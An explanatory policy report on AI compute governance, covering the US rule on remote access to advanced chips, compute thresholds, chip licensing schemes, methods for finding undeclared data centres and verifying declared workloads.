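BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally abolished it in a November 2026 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on model weights was abolished too, so that American licence, which was based on training compute, never had any practical effect.

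### How renting got round the chip controls

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s, as BIS tightened controls on chip sales to China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that rented computing to Chinese companies.

Whether this was ever legal is now in dispute. In October 2023, BIS barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. It now says the rule always covered renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity as a service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. If a data centre relied on this advice, BIS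 may now regard its old contracts as violations.

The rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" became public on 16 November 2026. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the bureau published it in the Federal Register on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, but the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

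### What needs a licence

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

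Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or 2,400 of the older A100s. The rule adds up the TPP a customer uses across linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads between them or copy data as a single system. A Chinese company renting 300 H100s at each of three linked sites would use about 4.7 million TPP per site but 14.2 million in total, which would require a licence.

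Adding up chips across sites is harder if the sites belong to different operators. A customer could rent 500 H100s from each of three companies that don't know about one another, for a total of 1,500. If it used them all for one training run, the sites might count as linked, since National Law Review describes the test as sharing computing resources or workloads. But no operator could tell that the sites were linked, and a supplier is responsible only for what it knows.

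Whether a licence is needed also depends on which customers' computing an operator adds together. Katten advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre without a licence, although together they would use more than nine times the limit. A separate, older control applies when one such company uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. It could apply to a Chinese company that rents 120 of the 200 H100s in a small facility, even though that is less than a sixth of the new limit.

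The ownership check is based first on where the customer has its headquarters and then on its ultimate parent company, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes earlier guidance in which BIS restated the same test for buying chips. If a Japanese customer trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company, or provides models to it, the computing can also count as computing for the Chinese company, even though that company did not sign the contract.

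Where a company has its headquarters is easier to verify than who controls it, but a company can move its headquarters. A start-up that leaves Beijing for Singapore and has no Chinese parent may pass the test with the same staff and investors. Data centres are also expected to find out whether people connected to the listed countries indirectly own or control a customer, which could raise questions about such a company.

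### What the supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, so a supplier could be tempted not to ask who a data centre's customers are. To discourage this, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not or cannot show who its customers are. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before it ships anything. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that the data centre made.

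The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre buys 5,000 chips for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the rental as a new transfer that needs its authorisation, even if the chips have not moved and the original seller is no longer involved. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement in writing.

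BIS has warned data centre operators that they could face export restrictions if they serve covered companies without a licence. The threat is serious for a company that needs a new generation of chips every few years, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants and does no other business with the United States.

### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre needs no licence for computing that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks the next video on a social network. Software that generates text, images, audio, video or program code does not qualify for this exemption. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks were made.

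This exemption is the only part of the rental control where the need for a licence depends on the purpose of the computing, and it is the hardest part to check. The same chips could rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and a supplier's report shows only what the customer promised. Katten also found that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by giving operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence. Until BIS resolves the contradiction, a data centre cannot safely rely on the exemption.

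### Five more countries and a 90-day wait

The rule also requires a licence for every shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), shipments to about 45 countries now need such licences. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

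Buyers in the five countries are exempt if they have an American headquarters or parent and the exporter files a monthly report with BIS. The exemption covers only the shipment, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still has to monitor how much computing it rents to Chinese customers.

Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said which factors it will weigh or what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending when the 90 days end.

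Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting or trans-shipping high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would complement the American rule, because an inspector could compare the chips a site imported with the electricity it draws.

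The November rule also requires chip manufacturers and packaging companies to obtain a licence before handing over advanced chips designed by a company that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. This addresses Huawei's alleged use of front companies to order chips from TSMC. The requirement also affects designers who are not suspected of wrongdoing. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approved status, because companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised.

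### What 12 million TPP measures

The limit covers how much computing power a customer can use at one time but not how long they use it, even though training compute is speed multiplied by time. A comparison of two customers illustrates this, on the usual assumption that H100s reach 40% of their top speed.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| H100s rented | 740 | 7,500 |
| Duration | one year | one day |
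| TPP | 11.7 million | 119 million |
| Licence needed | No | Yes |
| FLOP performed | 9.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^23 |

Customer A performs 36 times as many operations as Customer B and comes close to the European threshold for systemic risk, but only Customer B's data centre needs a licence.

However, a developer that needs more than a year for a training run that its competitors finish in a month will release a model that is already out of date. A limit on rented capacity also restricts how many experiments a company can run at once and how many users it can serve. The limit makes more sense as a way to slow down Chinese competitors than as a measure of how dangerous their models are. BIS (2026) gives an even narrower purpose, to stop companies from getting round the existing controls on physical shipments.

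The figure also does not reflect what the chips are used for. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to analyse scans needs its data centre to have a licence, while a developer that rents 700 to train a model for finding software flaws does not. BIS can correct the first error by granting the licence after case-by-case review, but such review cannot correct the second because nobody applies for a licence.

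The rental control appears not to cover chips inside the United States, since it applies to exports and to transfers abroad. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access by foreigners, including access to equipment in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

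### Customer checks and running totals

Know-your-customer checks for computing resemble the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The computing provider confirms who the customer is and who owns it, compares the names with government lists, and repeats the check when the ownership or the pattern of use changes.

Most leading AI developers rent their chips, so checks by a fairly small number of cloud companies could cover a large share of the biggest training runs. The November rule uses these checks to establish nationality. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models with potential for malicious cyber activity.

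A provider could also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, which would account for how long the chips are used, something the TPP limit does not measure. At 40% of its top speed, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. Providers already record chip-hours for billing. If they had to notify a regulator when a customer passed 700,000 chip-hours, a tenth of that total, the regulator would be warned well before the end of most runs.

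| H100s rented | Notice sent after | Run reaches 10^25 FLOP after |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 39 days | 390 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 days |

A company that runs a popular chatbot on 1,000 H100s would also trigger the notice after 29 days, without training anything. A running total is therefore best used as a reason to investigate, and the provider would then have to ask the customer what it was doing or look at patterns such as how closely the chips worked together.

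A customer could split its work among ten providers and stay below 700,000 chip-hours with each. To detect this, a central office would have to combine the totals from all ten and match them by the customer's real owner, in case it used a different company name with each provider. The office would then hold a record of how much computing every large customer buys, which would be very valuable to competitors. A separate rule would have to require reports from developers that own their chips.

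Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. A percentage is simple to audit but tracks the amount of computing even less well than TPP does. Under this rule, a data centre with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies. The BIS rule would require a licence for that many chips if they went to one customer.

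### Chips that need a renewed permit

All these licences exist on paper, and a chip works equally well without one. Offline licensing would make the chip itself enforce the licence. The regulator signs a digital file that names one chip and gives it an allowance, such as a period of time or a number of operations. The chip checks the signature with a key stored inside it and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new file. The method is called "offline" because the chip needs no network connection, since an employee can carry the file into the building on a memory stick.

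Allowances that expire would make smuggling less rewarding. A stolen chip with a 90-day allowance would work for 90 days at most, and the thief could not renew it without revealing who held the chip. The regulator could also refuse the next renewal if a data centre changed customers after delivery.

James Petrie described a minimal design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). He estimated that an update to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could add the scheme to existing chips within about a year. The chips would have to be able to verify that their firmware is genuine, refuse to go back to an older version, and store the count where the owner cannot change it. Public documents suggested that the H100 had these features. Petrie conceded that without new hardware, an attacker with physical access could defeat the scheme, though doing so reliably on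 thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

The design is therefore plausible but far less mature than location checks, which have been demonstrated on real chips. Nvidia also has a product with functions related to location checks. An update affects only chips whose owners install it, so a regulator would have to start with chips that have not yet been sold.

Even with a secure permit, a regulator could not tell what a group of chips did together. Ten thousand H100s with 1,000 hours each have 10 million chip-hours in total, enough for a run of more than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would have to add up the allowances it had granted, and either treat the total as the largest run the owner could attempt or find another way to measure the work.

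### Licences for training runs and developers

A training licence would use the same measure as existing compute thresholds, the total FLOP used in training. Before starting a run above the limit, the developer would submit its planned FLOP total, hardware and safety measures, and wait for the authority's approval. Erben and colleagues found that developers typically settle their chip allocation only three to four weeks before training. A three-month review would therefore leave expensive chips idle or force developers to plan much earlier.

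Licensing developers would avoid a decision on every training run. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for an American AI law in which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. The body could examine a company's security and testing once, then withdraw the licence if the company broke its conditions. This suits companies that train continuously, but someone would still have to choose whether to use compute, spending or test results to decide which companies need a licence.

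Proposals for international agreements use limits on training compute most directly, and two of the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

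| Limit | H100-hours at 40% | Computing cost | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $700,000 | A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $7 million | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $70 million | Probably GPT-4.5 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 700 million | $700 million | None of the models above |

The costs follow Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP.

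MIRI wants to halt progress towards more capable AI, so it sets its training limit well below what leading developers have already used. Aguirre's limit is above what today's models and moderately better ones need, because he wants to keep those while preventing systems that match or exceed people in all areas. He would also limit running a model to 10^20 operations a second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s, because a limit on training alone would not restrict what a model could do with enormous amounts of computing afterwards.

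The proposed limits also differ in how they allow for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today will need only 10^24 in a little under four years. If it falls threefold a year, this takes a little over six years, and if it falls 16-fold, about two and a half. A limit of 10^27 would therefore become far too generous within a few years unless governments kept lowering it. MIRI's limit starts with a large margin, and its agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which would require inspectors to monitor research as well as hardware.

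A low limit also requires much closer inspection. MIRI's agreement would put any cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold leaves a comfortable margin. But it is about a fiftieth of the American rental limit, and it would reach university departments and small companies that no current AI law covers. Under Aguirre's higher ceiling, an inspector could ignore a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

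### Objections to licensing

Licensing rules cost money even for companies that never need a licence. A European data centre with no Chinese customers still has to document who its customers are before it can buy advanced chips, because its supplier will otherwise face the presumption of knowledge. Katten recommends that lenders also check who a project's customers are before financing it. The rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review, and a large cloud company can spread the legal bill over many more customers than a small one can.

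Supporters can reply that data centres already check whether customers pay their bills and whether they are under sanctions, so the ownership check extends existing work. They can add that the threshold of 750 H100s leaves ordinary customers free to rent what they need. This reply is good for direct customers but weaker for brokers and resellers, whose own customers the data centre may never meet.

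Licences may also give more power to companies that are already powerful. In Malaysia, a local data-centre company now needs a licence to import chips that an American competitor can import with a monthly report. The argument for exempting American companies is that BIS can punish an American parent company more easily, but the exemption gives customers a reason to move to American providers, whether or not those providers are more careful. A developer licence could similarly favour established AI companies, because they would help to define good practice and new companies would have to meet that standard before they had any revenue. A high threshold for requiring a licence limits this effect as long as models above it remain very expensive.

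The objection about state power is the hardest to answer, because a licensing authority, unlike a register of what people own, can refuse permission. Under the November rule, BIS decides case by case without published criteria, can add countries to the list, and claims that the law already prohibited what its own advice once allowed. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 export-control statute lets BIS regulate computing services, and notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Offline licensing would give even more power to whoever held the signing key, who could shut down another country's data centres by refusing to renew their permits.

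Legislation can limit most of these powers. Congress could settle the question of authority, require BIS to publish its criteria, and set a deadline after which undecided applications are approved automatically. For offline permits, several governments could each hold part of the signing key, to prevent any one of them from issuing or withholding permits alone. This would protect buyers against one hostile government, but any government whose part was necessary could still block a renewal. The designers would have to decide whether chips keep running when that happens.

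## Finding undeclared data centres: detection studies

Registers, location checks and licences work only for chips that the authorities know about. If an owner hasn't declared its chips, a regulator has to find them by tracing sales, studying satellite images and electricity records, or talking to people who know where the chips are.

### The task that fails first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must follow every new chip into a monitored building, find existing chips that nobody declared, and stop the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules. For each task, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a prohibited project can become before enforcement stops working.

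Monitoring known chips costs more as a compute limit falls, because more owners could break the limit, but monitoring remains possible. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a building are doing, they can have its power cut. Tracking new chips also remains feasible because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply depends on three manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. A secret chip factory would be larger and easier to notice than the data centres inspectors would be looking for under the same limit.

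Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which give off less heat, use less power, employ fewer people and resemble many more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They also found that eight published proposals for AI agreements focus more on monitoring known chips than on the other two tasks.

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would need to search for undeclared data centres only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is technically possible today, but no government has built it. Chips still get past existing export controls, so for now inspectors would have to keep searching.

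### Chips without a known owner

One way to look for hidden data centres is to add up the chips manufacturers have sold and subtract those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to buyers in China and left 3.36 million in a category called "Other". These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total.

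Most of the "Other" chips are unlikely to be hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories in this category. CoreWeave, one of the cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. Accounting errors also end up in the category. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

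That error was as large as the amount that worries Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect further research to identify the owners of most of the remaining chips and leave about a million unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would draw about a gigawatt, as much as the largest data centres, so the limit rules out very little. The million chips could instead be spread across a hundred sites of 10,000 each. The limit is also not strict, because a company that Epoch AI has identified as an owner could still have a hidden data centre.

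Smuggling gives a better reason to expect hidden sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

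The first method depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total, and neither has been proved in court. Megaspeed is suspected because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

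Customs records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often classify goods differently, so a gap alone does not prove smuggling, but this one is large and fits the known routes.

None of this shows where the smuggled chips are or whether they work together. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests many small buyers. But the Financial Times identified one reseller that had reportedly sold about $400 million worth, so some buyers may have thousands of chips.

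### Cataloguing data centres

Epoch AI also searches for data centres. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an initial catalogue of 13 of the largest American sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a version that covered about 15% of the world's leading AI chips. Coverage has since grown quickly, to 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% on 3 December, according to its *Methodology*, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

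Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the other half is not necessarily hidden. A later count of 99 sites totalled 20.4 gigawatts of capacity, an average of about 200 megawatts each. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute.

The catalogue is also weak evidence of how well a blind search would work, because Epoch AI usually starts with a clue. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon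 and Microsoft. But all of these companies had permits, builders and neighbours, and none was trying to hide its data centre from the authorities.

### Recognising and measuring a site from above

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Moving fans leave coloured traces in some satellite images, which Epoch AI uses as a sign that a building is operating.

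The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site can do. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and fans and then calculates

computing power in watts = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

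Mistakes can be much larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type, and the formula gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but show no obvious fans from above, so a large site is not always recognisable.

The method also works where public records are scarce. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company statements and data on Chinese chips to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of electrical power for computing. That is fewer than 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, about half the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's H100. Less efficient chips make a site easier to find because the same amount of compute needs a larger site. Each more efficient generation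 of chips reduces the size needed.

### How reliable is the 10-megawatt figure?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program for identifying data centres. In its test, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

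Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score for large sites is also hard to judge, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many there were. If the classifier found 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. If it found 100 out of 100, the limit would be 3%.

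They don't report its false alarms either, and these matter even more in a search for something rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough to examine, and five contain hidden data centres. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Hidden data centres | Other buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings to examine | 5 | 99,995 |
| Flagged from satellite images (all hidden sites found, 1% false alarms) | 5 | about 1,000 |
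| Also flagged from power records (80% found, 5% false alarms) | 4 | about 50 |

An image check that wrongly flags only one ordinary building in a hundred still produces 200 false alarms for each real site. Adding power records reduces the list of flagged buildings to 54, few enough for inspectors to visit, but misses one of the five real sites. In practice the list would be longer, because the two checks make some of the same mistakes. For example, both could flag a refrigerated warehouse, which has large cooling units and uses electricity day and night. Inspectors would also have to remove declared data centres from the list first, since both checks would flag them.

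For these reasons, the 10-megawatt figure describes what a program can recognise when it looks in the right place. Finding such a site in a large country takes additional evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### How the signs fade with size

Detection should get harder below about 10 megawatts for physical reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres of three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100. Sastry and colleagues' figures imply slightly more power per chip.

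| H100-equivalents | Constant power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers usually make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs 2,000 square metres of floor space, and its towers would be unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Even 3% is a lot of buildings in a large country, so analysts also have to consider the size and arrangement of the towers.

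Cooling equipment no longer stands out at a site with 1,000 H100s, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but still capture only the outside of the building. Unlike satellites, they also need permission to enter the country's airspace. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because chips produce so much heat, but smaller sites produce less of it.

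Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because its load hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. An electricity company would notice a 10-megawatt customer with this pattern but could not tell what it was doing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and probably missed many. Other sites also run day and night, including smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, which have an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized customers. Outsiders also need the electricity company's help to see the records, and a government that is breaking an agreement would be unlikely to allow this.

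All this applies to owners who are not trying to hide their data centres. If owners do try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

### From a detectable site to a compute limit

A site's size can be used to estimate how much training it could do. The table assumes, as before, that H100s reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

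| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |

A site at the edge of reliable detection could therefore reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a month and the American one of 10^26 in less than a year. The limit of 10^24 that MIRI proposes for a treaty is much harder to enforce, because a site with 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month and would look like a hotel or a supermarket from above. Satellites would be far more useful for enforcing Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27, because a developer would need about 80,000 H100s and 80 megawatts to reach it within a year.

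These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve every time in the table if the chips still reached 40% of their top speed. Better training methods also shrink the site needed for a given capability. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, which is the middle estimate, a project that needs 10 megawatts today would need 1 megawatt in about 15 months.

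Slow projects give investigators more time to notice a hidden developer's staff, suppliers and electricity bills. A 290-day run gives them ten times as long as a 29-day run. A regulator that can't find small sites may still benefit from slowing them down, for example by keeping newer chips from smugglers.

### Training spread over many sites

The calculation so far assumes that a training run takes place in one building. In decentralised training, a developer spreads the run over several data centres. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that this could defeat rules that apply to a single facility, such as customer checks that start only above a certain amount of compute.

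The main technical obstacle to decentralised training is communication between sites. During training, the chips constantly adjust the model's parameters and must share the changes. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending one copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes almost two minutes. If the sites exchanged a full copy after each of 500,000 adjustments, the transfers alone would take nearly two years. Decentralised training therefore depends on methods that require much less communication.

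Many organisations have legitimate reasons to develop such methods. A company that can't get ten gigawatts of electricity in one place might get two gigawatts in each of five. Universities could combine their small clusters. According to Hyperdimensional, Google DeepMind had published the leading research by 2024, and OpenAI and Microsoft were rumoured to be investing heavily. As the practice becomes normal, heavy traffic between data centres will be a weaker sign that somebody is evading a rule.

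Hyperdimensional said it was unclear whether a developer could combine data centres that belonged to different companies or used different chips, how many sites could take part, and how far apart they could be. The post gave no size for any decentralised run, so it supports the claim that facility-based rules are vulnerable but doesn't show how large an evasive run could be.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Companies have little reason to split a run this way while large runs are legal, but under a ban, violators probably would. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that an agreement could safely exempt small data centres. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because a chip count covers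 every site, however the owner divides the work.

This works well for chips in a register, but not for those already missing from it. Ten hidden sites with 1,000 H100s each could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if splitting the work across sites caused no loss of efficiency, or in 59 days if it halved efficiency. Each site would draw only about 1 megawatt.

However, spreading the work across more sites gives investigators more chances to find one. If they had an independent 10% chance of finding each of the ten sites, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were 1%, the overall chance would be only about 10%. Decentralised training therefore helps a violator most when small sites are almost impossible to find. Satellites and power records are least effective at detecting such sites.

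### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

People can reveal a site that has no distinctive appearance. Three of Baker and colleagues' six main layers of verification are based on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

A whistleblower can solve the false-alarm problem by naming an address, so inspectors don't have to examine 100,000 buildings. The whistleblower's report may be false, but one visit can usually establish whether it is, if the agreement allows inspections at short notice. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, while most technical methods still need research. Scher and Thiergart also expect these programmes to be effective, because they have a long record in other fields and can expose almost any kind of violation.

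How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, and one known to 20 people would have an 18% chance. The true figures could be much lower, since a government can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. Smaller projects also employ fewer people, so they are harder to detect through whistleblowing as well as by physical means.

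Inspectors can interview engineers without waiting for anyone to come forward. Questioning them separately and comparing their accounts makes a false story harder to maintain, but the method fails if the engineers can lie convincingly.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other government's consent by recruiting informants or intercepting communications. They can also combine weak clues, such as a missing shipment, an unusual power load and a group of engineers who have changed jobs. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, and other governments have little reason to accept an accusation they cannot check. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem and uses satellite images to assess what governments tell it and to plan its inspections. An AI agreement would also need inspectors who could visit a suspected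 site and count the chips there.

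## Checking what declared chips are used for: engineering evidence

An inspector who has found a data centre and counted its chips still doesn't know whether they train models, answer users' questions or stand idle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Finding out what the chips are doing requires workload verification, which Baker and colleagues divide into two tasks: confirming that each declared job ran as described, and that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

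The least intrusive methods use records that cloud companies already keep, and the most intrusive need new circuits inside the chip. Many current designs develop parts of a 2023 scheme.

### Shavit's snapshots

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to verify limits on large training runs. Ansari and Scher and Thiergart describe how it works:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the chip's memory, which during training holds part of the model's weights. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
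2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the data, code, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the snapshots or hashes from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer submits its transcripts to a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The verifier re-runs parts of the training there to check that the transcripts lead to the weights in the snapshots.

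A hidden training run leaves snapshots that match no transcript, and inspectors need to draw only one of them to detect the run. If an operator has 100,000 H100s and each saves one snapshot a day at a random time, they produce 36.5 million snapshots a year. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 290,000 chip-days, so it leaves about 290,000 snapshots.

| Hidden run | Snapshots it leaves | Share of all snapshots | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
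|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 8% | 36 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290,000 | 0.8% | about 370 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.08% | about 3,700 |

Saving a snapshot every ten days would leave these shares unchanged, so the samples would stay the same size. But inspectors have to spread the sample over many chips, because 370 snapshots from a few chips would miss a hidden run on the others.

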